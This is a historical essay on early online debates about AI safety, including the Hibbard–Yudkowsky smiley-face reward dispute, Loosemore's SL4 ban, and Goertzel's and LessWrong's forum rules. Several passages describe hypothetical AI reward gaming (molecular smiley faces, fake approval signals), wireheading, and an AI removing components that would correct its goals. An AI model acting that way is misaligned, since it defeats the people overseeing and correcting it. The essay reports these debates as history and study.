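On 12 June, Yudkowsky explained his doubt more clearly than he had in 2003. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, since any program can tell two different images apart by comparing them. The question was whether the AI would group the smiley face with smiling humans, and nothing in the image settles that.

In his example, an AI trains on three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. It becomes superintelligent and encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. Its programmers want it to accept only the human smiles, but a rule that accepts smiley faces too would also fit every training example. More intelligence wouldn't help the AI determine which rule the programmers had in mind, and by then a vast number of molecular smiles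 would far outweigh their frowns.

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 15 June that humans clearly agree a smiley face isn't a human, and that an AI will learn this if it is reinforced for agreeing with humans. He found it inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to match this consensus. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept attributing a particular algorithm to him, when he had left the algorithm open because nobody knew the right one.

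Human agreement supplies information that the twelve dogs, cats and boats couldn't, and it could correct mistakes as new cases came up. This makes the 2004 design better than the 2001 one, and Yudkowsky was too quick to treat them as the same. But the AI can still look for easier sources of agreement, such as the tiny speakers Yudkowsky imagined chirping "Yes! Good job!" People can also correct the AI only while they are able to object and it lets their objections change it.

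Yudkowsky's strongest argument on that last point was one he had made in December 2002 and didn't repeat in his two long replies of June 2006. An AI that plans by its present goals and can rewrite itself will have reason to remove any component that would change those goals, because with different goals its future self would pursue something else. The relearning process in Hibbard's new design is such a component. Hibbard had answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that a robust reinforcement learner would have a simulation model, but the AI in Yudkowsky's argument already had one and used it to predict the change.

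Meanwhile Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, objected that an AI with all six safeguards could still find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard said he meant long-term satisfaction with life, and that most people wouldn't see that in someone in such a state. He asked why the AI would do something that people clearly didn't want. Powell answered that Hibbard's AI, unlike Powell, cared only about what made people happy and not about what they said they wanted. Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express their emotions.

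Yudkowsky and Hibbard never agreed on a version of the criticism. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation, arguing that nothing in the 2004 paper would be as clear to a newcomer. He planned to add a footnote about the newer design, with a link to Hibbard's rebuttal. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to reason.

Hibbard had nevertheless changed his design between 2001 and 2004, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the delay claim. His stated reasons differed from Yudkowsky's. In the 2004 paper, he argued that fixed recognition would be unsafe in a changing world, and in 2006 he added that people might evolve into other physical forms. He still wasn't sure that hard-wired recognition would lead to disaster. The argument on the lists may have influenced him, but he didn't credit it.

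### Where the messages went

The table lists the saved messages by the addresses on them. Wta-talk was the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list.

| Date | Sender | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI |
| 10 May 2003 | Yudkowsky | SL4, AGI |
| 11 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI |
| 14 May 2003 | Schoon | SL4, AGI |
| 16 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI |
| 21 May 2003 | Atkins | SL4 |
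| 26 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4 |
| 29 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4 |
| 29 May 2003 | Yudkowsky | SL4 |
| 30 May 2003 | Hibbard | SL4 |
| 5 June 2006 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI, extropy-chat, wta-talk |
| 6 June 2006 | Yudkowsky | SL4, AGI, extropy-chat, wta-talk |
| 7 June 2006 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI, extropy-chat, wta-talk |
| 8 June 2006 | Hibbard, answering Powell | SL4 |
| 12 June 2006 | Yudkowsky | SL4, AGI, extropy-chat, wta-talk |
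| 15 June 2006 | Hibbard | SL4, AGI, extropy-chat, wta-talk |

The AGI list stopped receiving the discussion between 16 and 21 May 2003. In the saved messages, nobody asks for it to be left out and no moderator appears. The most likely explanation is the reply button, which on each list sent an answer to that list alone. Writers could override this, as both men did in 2006, when they kept copying in the other three lists even though the saved copies directed replies to SL4. On 26 May 2003, Hibbard wrote that the discussion had split into many threads and that he was bringing them together, but he sent the result only to SL4.

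This record is incomplete. Hibbard chose which messages to save, and searches haven't found either list's own copy of the May 2003 thread, so part of the discussion may have continued on the AGI list without him. His website directs readers to SL4's archive for the rest, which suggests that most of it was there. Messages addressed to a list also may not have reached it. In June 2006, Hibbard's recent posts to extropy-chat had all bounced, and he had to ask someone to forward his message.

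On the surviving evidence, someone who read only the AGI list in 2003 would have seen the case for regulation, the dispute over base values and Schoon's bliss robots, but missed the draft law and the mannequins. The objection most useful to someone designing a reward system was posted to the other list. It didn't reach the AGI list until June 2006, when it appeared in a much better form as the smiley-face argument. Goertzel probably saw it sooner, since Hibbard was already quoting Goertzel's comments on the debate in May 2003.

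## The ban of Richard Loosemore from SL4, 2006

No moderator stepped in when Yudkowsky argued with Goertzel about AIXI or with Hibbard about smiley faces. In August 2006, two months after his last long reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky banned another AGI researcher, Richard Loosemore, from SL4. The ban followed a quarrel about a psychology experiment, though Loosemore had also been arguing on the list for at least a year that SIAI had the wrong idea of how an AI's motives would work.

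### Linda the bank teller

In the spring of 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of his second chapter for Bostrom's book, on biases in judging global risks. The excerpt described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects read that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They then chose the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second.

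This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people judge how well each statement fits the description of Linda, instead of how likely it is to be true.

In a message of 3 May, *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), Loosemore objected that the students had probably answered a different question. He argued that in ordinary conversation, "bank teller" seems to mean "bank teller and not a feminist" when it is offered beside "bank teller and feminist". To use invented numbers, suppose that among 1,000 women like Linda, 50 are bank tellers and 40 of those are feminists. The students are wrong if the question compares the 40 with all 50 bank tellers, as it does when read strictly, but right if it compares them with the 10 who are not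 feminists, as it does on Loosemore's reading. He thought an honest questioner would have said explicitly that Linda the bank teller might or might not be a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tried almost exactly that in their 1983 paper. They changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of subjects still got it wrong. Loosemore's reading may therefore explain some of the original 85%, but most subjects made the mistake without it.

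Loosemore admitted that another example in Yudkowsky's chapter was harder for him. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. A separate group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and gave higher figures. Neither group saw the other's question, so the contrast between the two couldn't have affected how they interpreted their own. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed an earthquake would cause a flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said this would need testing. His explanation is quite plausible, but the students' forecasts were still wrong, because adding a detail made a disaster seem more likely when it should have seemed less likely.

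The thread had begun as an argument over how to criticise predictions like those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Loosemore ended by applying his point to AGI. He worried that researchers who thought of the human mind as a bad calculator of probabilities would overlook the more powerful things it was doing and miss evidence they needed to build an AI.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In his first reply, Yudkowsky called this an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experiments had repeatedly disproved, and he told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore answered that he had discussed these issues at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, whom he knew from two universities, and listed other researchers he thought would side with him.

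He also described trying another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems on himself. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and a player wins money if a chosen sequence turns up in a series of rolls. The choices include RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a green added in front, so the first turns up whenever the second does, but most people prefer the second because it has a more typical share of greens. Loosemore had forgotten the point of the problem and picked the second. He said he had been rushing, hadn't noticed that one string was shorter, and had looked at the proportions of the colours.

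Yudkowsky rebutted this on 25 August. He correctly pointed out that judging by the proportions was the standard explanation, which anyone who had read the first chapters of a book on the subject would recognise. A player has no reason to look for an implied meaning in a game of dice, so Loosemore's own slip counted against his conversational theory.

But Loosemore also argued that the mechanisms behind such errors might be useful, even necessary, to a mind. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He wrote that these shortcuts often give good results and that a school of psychologists studies their advantages, but complained that Loosemore showed no sign of knowing this school either. By then they disagreed less about human psychology than about whether Loosemore was competent to discuss it.

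To check, Yudkowsky looked up two of the names in Loosemore's message, Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, and found no papers by them in the field of heuristics and biases. But Loosemore had mentioned Johnson-Laird as someone whose work he criticised. He had also named Barbara Mellers, whom Yudkowsky didn't look up. A few years earlier, Mellers had refereed a dispute about the Linda problem between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together. The three reported in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) that asking about numbers of women instead of probabilities didn't remove the error on its own. The error disappeared when they also removed the filler items and used Hertwig's clearer phrases, such as "who are", but Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the findings differently.

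The study shows that specialists were still arguing about the wording in 2001, which Yudkowsky's reply did not mention. It doesn't vindicate Loosemore, though, because Hertwig's reading was different from his. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) describes the fallacy as a reliable finding of more than 40 years of studies, though the rate ranges from 80% or more for some events to almost nothing for others. Costello and Watts proposed that people follow probability theory with random noise added, which is neither Loosemore's view nor the one Yudkowsky defended.

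### The ban

Loosemore could still post on the evening of 26 August, when he sent the list part 9 of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), which repeated his May message about Linda. People later cited message 15895 in SL4's August archive for the ban. The account below of the grounds for the ban is based on arguments on LessWrong and Facebook in 2012, not on the wording of that message.

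Yudkowsky said in 2012 that Loosemore had lied about his credentials, and that this made him a troll rather than merely a nuisance. Loosemore denied any dishonesty and said Yudkowsky had taken his words out of context to make it look as though he had claimed things he hadn't. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had concluded that Loosemore wasn't really a cognitive scientist because Loosemore was ignorant of a well-known experiment. The commenter objected that people forget things in heated arguments and that some cognitive scientists aren't very good.

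On 25 August, Yudkowsky had made the milder accusation that Loosemore didn't know the relevant field existed. He wrote that he wouldn't say Loosemore was "bluffing", since Loosemore couldn't have known that his reading lay outside a field he was unaware of. If the ban message did accuse Loosemore of lying, Yudkowsky gave two different explanations of the same behaviour within a month. Gaps in Loosemore's reading would also be weak evidence that he had invented his career.

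Loosemore thought he was banned because he had offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute. He said that anyone on the list could propose the expert, that he had agreed to accept the verdict, and that the ban followed shortly afterwards. Some LessWrong members found the offer obnoxious because they thought facts and logic should settle a scientific argument. But the offer had a precedent in this field, since Kahneman had agreed to an arbiter on nearly the same question.

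Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky took part in the argument he ended. The Extropians list had an appeal panel, but nobody in 2012 mentioned SL4 having anything similar.

### What Loosemore had against SIAI's theory

In August 2005, Loosemore posted his argument about AI motives, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, to SL4 (Loosemore, 2005). He assumed that an AI would have an intellect and, beneath it, a separate motivation system that decided what gave it pleasure. If its designers built in only curiosity, he argued, the AI would read its own blueprint and learn that its pleasure came from a module. It would then realise that it could install other modules and learn to enjoy anything, including making paperclips.

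At that point, Loosemore argued, the AI would see that possible motives fall into two classes. Some, including indifference, might eventually lead it to wipe out all sentient life. Compassion would limit its later experiments on itself so that it, at least, would never cause such a disaster. With no reason to prefer either class, he thought, it would lean slightly towards compassion because it would understand that sentient beings had made its thinking possible. It would then shut down rival AIs until it had made them compassionate too. He called this choice the hinge point in the history of the solar system, and conceded that the outcome wasn't certain.

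Brian Atkins of SIAI had already asked where, in the running of its software, an AI that wants only to make paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore replied that he sometimes lost his temper with his son, regretted it, and would gladly have switched off his anger for good. He said this wish came from self-knowledge alone, but it more likely came from his love for his son. Atkins had the stronger argument, because the AI in Loosemore's example has no such second motive, and it can't lean towards protecting rare and fragile beings unless it already cares about them a little.

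That October Loosemore made a more practical proposal, for software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer build 100 different designs for a mind in a week, give them all the same experiences, compare how stable they were, and start on another 100 the week after. He dismissed proofs about how an AGI would behave. Another subscriber, Michael Wilson, quoted a passage in which Loosemore compared them to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf.

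Wilson answered Loosemore point by point in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Michael Wilson, 2005). He wrote that people can't invent designs that fast, so the hundred designs would have to be either very simple or very much alike. He thought part of the plan was reasonable, and likened it to the experiments on AI goals that Goertzel had long favoured. Loosemore complained that SIAI had no workable theory of Friendly AI, just "armchair speculation". Wilson admitted that he had no such theory himself, but said that such theories take years of preliminary work and that he could see SIAI making progress.

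In 2012 Loosemore summarised his objection. He wrote that SIAI assumed an advanced AI would be driven by a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a score for the AI to maximise. He thought other mechanisms would probably replace such designs, which existed only in theory and might be too unstable ever to reach human intelligence. He also thought a different motivation system might be extremely stable, and therefore "both friendly and safe". Someone replied that stability is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. That is a fair answer to his step from stability to safety, but it doesn't address his doubt that AIs driven by utility functions could reach human intelligence. If they can never become very intelligent, nobody will build the superintelligent versions that people warn about.

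SL4's readers had already had a year to consider the objection when Loosemore was banned, and they had answered its weakest part. The question of which designs would be stable was still open, and Loosemore, who was keenest to pursue it, could no longer post. His later statements differ on what else the ban covered. In one comment he said Yudkowsky had forbidden discussion of him, which would have left others free to take up his ideas about motivation. In another he said Yudkowsky had ended discussion of "the topic", but even that may have covered only the conjunction fallacy.

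The argument continued on another email list, where subscribers later compared an AI that worked through a stack of goals with one driven by many urges and constraints. One of them thought the second kind would have to work out what utility function its urges added up to before it could improve itself. Loosemore also later wrote a book chapter with Goertzel, so at least one prominent AGI builder was still listening to him. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he argued that an AI built to be friendly but about to do something dreadful would notice the incoherence in its own design and correct it. He posted a version on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. His argument resembles Hibbard's reply about smiley faces, and Bostrom's 1998 point that understanding doesn't bring motivation counts against it.

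### Memories of the ban

The 2012 recollections come mostly from LessWrong comments on a critique of SIAI by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. Loosemore, by then teaching at Wells College in New York State, wrote that the critique didn't go far enough. He called SIAI "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed" and said its supporters had spent six years bringing up the ban to discredit him. Others pointed out that LessWrong's readers had heavily upvoted Karnofsky's criticism. Loosemore said this was because SIAI wanted Karnofsky's money.

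Muehlhauser, then running SIAI, had defended the ban on Facebook a few weeks earlier. Loosemore had complained there that LessWrong had thrown his comments in the trash. Muehlhauser replied that readers had merely voted them down, which hid them behind a link. He called the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and likened it to the messages that had got Loosemore banned from SL4. His evidence about those earlier messages was a link to message 15895, which Yudkowsky himself had written, so Muehlhauser is a poor second witness to what happened in 2006. In the LessWrong thread, he added that he had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about matters fundamental to SIAI, and that Yudkowsky had still backed him to run it.

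Former SL4 subscribers were divided. One thought Yudkowsky was "basically correct" but found the ban more than a little disproportionate, since another subscriber had wasted everyone's time for years by misunderstanding Gödel's theorem and hadn't been banned. Yudkowsky made his remark about credentials in reply to this. Another, who was 16 at the time and hadn't followed all the technical details, was sure Yudkowsky wouldn't have lied. A LessWrong member who went back and read the debate concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but seemed "somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise". Another blamed both men and thought nobody should have the power to ban his own opponent.

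The most damaging account for Yudkowsky came from a witness whom another commenter called Phil. He remembered Loosemore as undiplomatic but obviously not a troll, and said Yudkowsky had labelled him a stupid troll instead of addressing his arguments. Phil also said that traffic on SL4 then fell for months, probably because the affair had disgusted most participants, and that many of them moved to a new list Goertzel had started.

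Searches have turned up no monthly message counts for the autumn of 2006, so Phil's claim that traffic dropped rests on his memory. If the archive numbers its messages in a single sequence from February 2000, the number of the ban message implies that SL4 had averaged about 200 messages a month up to then. The part of his claim about a new list fits the dates, since Goertzel's Singularity list was in use by October. His explanation for the decline is harder to accept as it stands, because the blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 and Yudkowsky began doing much of his writing there, which could also have reduced traffic on SL4.

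## Separate lists for AGI and for the Singularity

Phil probably meant the Singularity list when he recalled SL4 subscribers leaving for a new list of Goertzel's. Goertzel then owned two lists, one for AGI and one for the future AGI was supposed to bring. This was the closest any list owner came to officially separating work on building AGI from discussion of its consequences, but the separation was looser than the lists' names imply and may have come later than Goertzel remembered.

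### When the lists began

In an undated post, Goertzel wrote that he had started both lists in 2004. The AGI list is certainly older than that.

Before the AGI list existed, Goertzel tried to compare AGI designs on SL4. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), dated 20 May 2002, set out questions for designers to answer about their own systems. Goertzel admitted that the questions leaned towards his own approach, so he asked for comments on them first. He then planned to answer the questions for Novamente and try to get other designers to do the same for their systems. The document uses the term "Artificial General Intelligence", so Legg must have suggested it by that spring, a little earlier than Goertzel later remembered.

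The AGI list was running by December 2002. A message from Goertzel defending the new name seems slightly older, since he gave his age as 35 and he turned 36 on December 8. He wrote that a milder name did no harm if it helped funders and journal editors take the work seriously. He later told Muehlhauser that he knew "Real AI" was too edgy, because narrow AI is real too. Wanting to look respectable would also have been a good reason to keep talk of the Singularity on another list, but no message has been found in which he gave that reason.

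The Singularity list may have opened later than 2004. In June 2006 Hibbard sent his replies to Yudkowsky about smiley faces to four lists but not to the Singularity list, which would have been an obvious place for them. Phil's memory of a new list that autumn also suggests a later opening. This evidence is not conclusive, because a quiet list could have existed for two years without Hibbard belonging to it.

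The opening date matters for the delay claim. If the Singularity list opened in 2006, the AGI list had no companion for more than three years, including during the AIXI debate and Hibbard's critique. Goertzel would have tolerated those arguments when he had no second list of his own to send them to, so his tolerance is weaker evidence of how he would have treated a safety thread in 2007.

### What belonged where

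Goertzel described the lists' scope in a few words, as "AGI discussion" and "Singularity discussion". Searches haven't found a fuller charter for either.

Goertzel's lists sorted messages by subject, and the same person could join both. SL4, by contrast, grew out of a minority view on the Extropians list. In an interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalled SL4 as "sort of an extremist offshoot" of that list. By his account, most Extropians expected slightly improved humans to stay in charge, while perhaps a tenth, including himself and Yudkowsky, thought machines could become incomparably more intelligent.

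Sorting by subject left no obvious list for discussing safety. In August 2008, Goertzel introduced speculative notes on what he called goal drift in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel 2008). An AGI starts with one top-level goal, repeatedly rewrites its own code, and ends up with a different goal through side effects that nobody intended, including the AGI. He said he hadn't solved the problem but had found some new ways to think about it and formalise it. The problem resembles the worry he had put to Yudkowsky in 2001, that friendliness might not survive to an AI's ninety-ninth generation.

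The problem can be put in a form that any engineer would recognise. Suppose each revision has a small probability *ε* of changing the goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives *n* revisions is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If *ε*, the chance of losing the goal in any one revision, is one in a thousand, the goal has a 90% chance of surviving 100 revisions, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. A 90% chance of surviving a million revisions would require an *ε* of about one in ten million. These figures are invented, and a real system might check each revision against the last or learn to make safer ones. A programmer could call this a reliability problem and post it to the AGI list, while someone thinking about what a machine whose goal had changed would do to people could just as reasonably post it to the Singularity list.

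The moderators Goertzel named in his undated post suited the subjects of the two lists. John Rose, who helped him run the AGI list, was presumably the John G. Rose who took part in its technical arguments about complexity and intelligence. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, and Amara Angelica, of Ray Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, helped with the Singularity list. But Goertzel was describing a later period, when he thought social networks had made mailing lists less important. He didn't say when the three had started, so they may not have been involved with the lists before 2010.

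He wrote the post to announce a new web page for joining and leaving the lists, because the old page had been on a site that went offline years earlier. In the years between, newcomers would have had trouble finding out how to join either list, which may have kept more people away than any rule about topics.

### The threads that tried engineers' patience

It is not known whether Goertzel or another moderator ever asked subscribers to move a thread about safety or AGI's social effects to the Singularity list. Searches have found no such request, but they have covered only a small sample of the AGI list's messages and none of the Singularity list's, so this is very weak evidence that none was made. The sample does show some of the discussion that an impatient engineer might have wanted off the AGI list in 2008, and little of it was about danger.

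In July 2008, a thread about how the brain binds separate features into a single perception turned personal, and two subscribers accused each other of arguing dishonestly. One told the other that giving reasons for his criticisms would improve his reputation on the list.

Other subscribers doubted that the builders were going about AGI in the right way. That October, one who admitted knowing almost nothing about programming told Goertzel that everyone in the field, Goertzel included, was avoiding the problem of creativity. Goertzel referred him to his own 1997 book on the subject. He added that creativity depends on many processes working together, mostly unconsciously, and that describing them would take a long, technical explanation. His email signature at the time quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that nobody would ever attempt anything if they had to overcome every possible objection first.

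Loosemore made a harder objection on the AGI list, which he called the complex systems problem. In some systems, simple parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole very hard to predict from the design. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. People mostly discover the patterns it produces by running it. In one undated message, Loosemore explained that he had used the game to make a point about testing, within a larger argument about how to engineer AI systems. A subscriber who mocked his manner conceded that some of his posts were insightful. The subscriber agreed that self-organising systems were hard to control, but argued that the human brain manages it well enough for most babies to turn out roughly as planned.

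If Loosemore was right, his argument was also about safety, because engineers who can't predict what a design will do can't promise that it will be safe. His opponent's comparison with babies is not very reassuring, since a small proportion of bad outcomes matters much more in a machine that can outthink everyone. But a moderator could easily have treated the argument as a debate about whether AGI engineering is possible at all, so narrowing the list to practical engineering could have removed a warning about AGI without anyone intending to restrict discussion of safety.

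By the autumn of 2008 Goertzel had good reason to want a narrower list, and a proposal to restrict it to engineering may well be among that season's messages. Until someone finds one, it is impossible to say what he would have excluded or how subscribers would have responded. He later told Shapira that it was absurd to debate whether humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, but worth arguing about whether an AGI that starts with humanlike values would keep them or drift towards something "utterly different". If he felt the same way in 2008, he would have tired of people who doubted AGI sooner than of people who feared it.

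If he did try to keep speculation off the AGI list, he had limited success. A LessWrong reader who later looked through the list was horrified that he repeatedly answered a subscriber who thought a newborn mind needed only physics to become a complete AGI. In February 2017, subscribers were still arguing about meditation and about whether a program could integrate information without being truly intelligent.

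### Why engineers might want their own list

It takes one sentence to ask why AGI researchers ignore creativity, but a useful answer may take Goertzel a chapter. If a forum lets anyone reopen such questions, they will use up the time of the people best able to answer them, and those people may stop reading. When Goertzel tried to compare designs in 2002, he needed several builders to describe their systems in detail and study one another's answers. They would have been more likely to do this on a list where nobody interrupted to ask whether machines can think. A safety argument about a particular design needs the same kind of reader, so a quieter engineering list could have helped safety too, provided the list's owner counted such arguments as engineering.

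The first AGI conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, had a similar division. Its organisers put papers on the ethical and social implications of AGI in a workshop after the main programme, so an engineer could attend the whole main conference and skip them. The listed workshop papers included Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War*, J. Storrs Hall's *Engineering Utopia*, and a paper by Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj on the stages of ethical development in AGI systems. The separation wasn't strict, since the workshop also included a paper on OpenCog, a software framework for building AGI, and the publisher printed the workshop papers in the same volume as the rest.

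If this arrangement were repeated often enough, engineers could come to think that risk is a subject for other people. In an interview that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". But he was speaking of AI developers in general, most of whom had probably never read either of Goertzel's lists.

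A more specific danger is that dividing the subjects could separate a safety argument from one of its premises. In 2003, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had disputed whether Goertzel could safely learn about AI morality from experience. The answer depended partly on how fast the AI would improve. Teaching methods belonged naturally on the AGI list, while the speed of improvement nearly defined the Singularity list's subject. A builder who read only about teaching methods could find Goertzel's position sensible without learning that it relied on a disputed forecast.

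This drawback would have mattered little to anyone who read both lists. It would have affected engineers who joined only the AGI list, perhaps because they found the word "Singularity" embarrassing.

### Readers and traffic

The number of engineers in that position is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a subscriber list for either forum, and searches found no usable count of messages on the Singularity list, so its traffic can't be compared with the AGI list's.

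The AGI list's traffic can be estimated only very roughly. In one web archive, Goertzel's call to the list for papers for the Memphis conference is message number 5,893. He sent the same call to SL4 in April 2007. If he sent both at the same time, and the archive's numbering began with the list's first messages in late 2002, the AGI list had averaged a little over 110 messages a month, somewhat more than half of SL4's average up to Loosemore's ban. Traffic may have grown a great deal over those four years, and the archive may be missing messages.

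There is better evidence that the AGI list shared an audience with SL4. In both copies of the call, including the one posted to SL4 as *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Goertzel said he hoped to see many members of "this email list" at the conference. He evidently still regarded SL4 as a place to find people who might write technical papers about AGI, even after its quarrels of the previous summer.

Goertzel's jobs also spanned the subjects of his two lists. The AGI list's sponsor, according to its footer, was AGIRI, a non-profit institute for AGI research. AGIRI's director, Bruce Klein, was also president of Goertzel's company Novamente. By October 2008 Goertzel was signing his messages to the list as chief executive of Novamente and Biomind and as director of research at SIAI.

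## LessWrong and the later forums

Goertzel set up separate mailing lists for AGI and the Singularity. In February 2009, shortly before opening LessWrong, Yudkowsky announced that members should not discuss either subject for the site's first two months. LessWrong's wiki page *Topic that must not be named* confirms that the moratorium ran until the end of April. Members began calling the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and SIAI "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

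### Why the site opened without AI

Yudkowsky explained his reasons in *And say no more of it* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He apologised to readers with no interest in the Singularity for having spent months writing about it on Overcoming Bias. He wanted the new site to have a general audience and feared that it would otherwise "narrow itself down and disappear".

In his experience, the prospect of finally building a Friendly AI also made handing out flyers about clear thinking seem dull to people who wanted to help, even though outsiders could do little of the research themselves. He found this odd, since the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project, which should have made people keener to hand them out. He had tried for years to start a Singularity movement directly, with little success. His new plan was to teach people to reason well and recruit some of them afterwards.

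The moratorium covered both how to build an AGI and how to make one safe. It may have affected who joined, since people who came for advice on clear thinking had no particular reason to know how to program an AI.

Not everyone welcomed the announcement. One reader, who had started reading two months earlier for the AI posts, begged Yudkowsky to bring them back. Another, Kennaway, wrote that if he had concrete ideas for a strong AI, he would start coding at once and worry about Friendliness only if the program worked well enough to make it a serious question. Yudkowsky replied that a method that suits a web startup doesn't necessarily suit a machine that starts out dumber than its maker and ends up smarter.

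Members enforced the rule themselves. When one member listed his unorthodox opinions that spring, including several about AI, another thanked him and said the thread should stop until May. Some wanted a sister site on the same software for AGI and the Singularity. Anna Salamon of SIAI liked the idea because the sister site's readers could be expected to know LessWrong's material, while LessWrong's readers wouldn't have to know the sister site's. Someone pointed out that people on the main site still couldn't mention AGI where it was relevant, and suggested tags that would let each reader hide a subject.

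Discussion of AI resumed after April. Yudkowsky had hoped AI would be one cause among several, but a later commenter on his announcement observed that SIAI was the only organised cause that had appeared.

### Sorting by votes

To stop a thread on SL4, Yudkowsky had to write to the list and say so. On LessWrong, readers could push a message out of sight without writing anything. A later revision of *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the rules:

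| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Voting on a comment or a discussion post | Worth 1 point either way |
| Voting on a post in the main area | Worth 10 points either way |
| Posting in the discussion area | Requires 2 points |
| Posting in the main area | Requires 20 points |
| Voting things down | Limited to four times the voter's own points |
| Reading a comment that has fallen to −3 | Requires a click, unless the reader has changed the setting |

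A comment's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with 40 votes for and 43 against was treated the same as one with none for and three against. Editors also picked "promoted" posts for the front page and could remove off-topic top-level posts. The page advised people whose comments kept scoring badly to change their approach or "choose a different venue". SL4 posters who strayed might be politely referred to the archives, whereas LessWrong posters got a score and had to guess whether readers had found the comment off topic, badly argued or merely disagreeable.

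Yudkowsky wanted members to use this power freely. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool arrives, the knowledgeable members feel obliged to correct him, and those with the best alternatives leave. He had seen communities of rationalists collapse because they trusted their moderators too little. He wrote that LessWrong's members had to trust themselves. He bet that when they wanted to vote a comment down but worried that they only disagreed with it, the comment really was poor nine times out of ten.

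He gave no evidence for that figure, and the tenth comment might be a sound objection from an engineer who hadn't learned the site's vocabulary. But some criticism did well in the voting, including Karnofsky's critique of SIAI.

Votes also gave individual members a way to drive others away. In July 2014 a moderator banned the user Eugine_Nier for "mass downvote harassment", according to the title of the announcement listed in LessWrong's *LW Moderation*.

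Yudkowsky, the owner, also kept his older powers. At the end of 2012 he wrote down the rules he had been applying informally. Under them, he might delete comments if people kept discussing a topic other than rationality after he had asked them to stop. Wei Dai replied that his own list had worked without controversy for at least a decade with no moderation policy beyond blocking spam and the occasional stray post, and that he would prefer equally light moderation on LessWrong.

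### Wei Dai's invitation

Wei Dai had nevertheless moved most of his online discussion to LessWrong by March 2010, when he posted *everything-list and the Singularity* to his list. He wrote the post because the cosmologist Max Tegmark had just joined SIAI's advisory board, which already included Bostrom. Tegmark and Bostrom were two of the three authors whose work Dai had cited when he founded the list.

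He first posted on LessWrong to find a different audience for his ideas on decision theory and probability, and he stayed for the format. People could vote on posts and comments, the layout made discussions easier to follow, and members held one another to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. No rule had pushed him off the mailing list he owned.

His invitation warned that LessWrong expected new members to know the state of the art in rationality before posting, and especially before arguing with anyone. His examples were Bayesianism, the psychology of biases, and Aumann's result that rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing. This was much more preparation than SL4 had asked of newcomers, which was to read the list for a week.

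John Mikes, a subscriber, followed the links and found Yudkowsky's writing frightening but exciting. He thought the discussion below it was mediocre, "especially with watching the number of points assigned".

Three weeks later someone calling himself Skeletori replied on the everything-list with some tentative arguments against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that self-improvement is a search through a vast space, guided by rules of thumb at best, and that such searches usually get stuck for long periods. Jason Resch asked him to imagine a program that evolves better chip designs and then moves onto the best chip, where it evolves designs faster. Resch also imagined uploaded people thinking a million times faster than everyone else, who would live through about 2,700 years in a day. Within two days Skeletori said he now understood what people meant by the Singularity and could well believe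 in a large acceleration of events. He still wanted a way to measure intelligence before he would talk about exponential growth in it.

The invitation to leave the list therefore started a decent beginner's argument about AI on the list. Skeletori could have made the same case on LessWrong, but members there would have expected him to do the background reading first.

### The OpenCog thread

LessWrong's required reading covered probability, bias and philosophy, but not how to build anything. By about 2014, some members thought this omission was a serious weakness.

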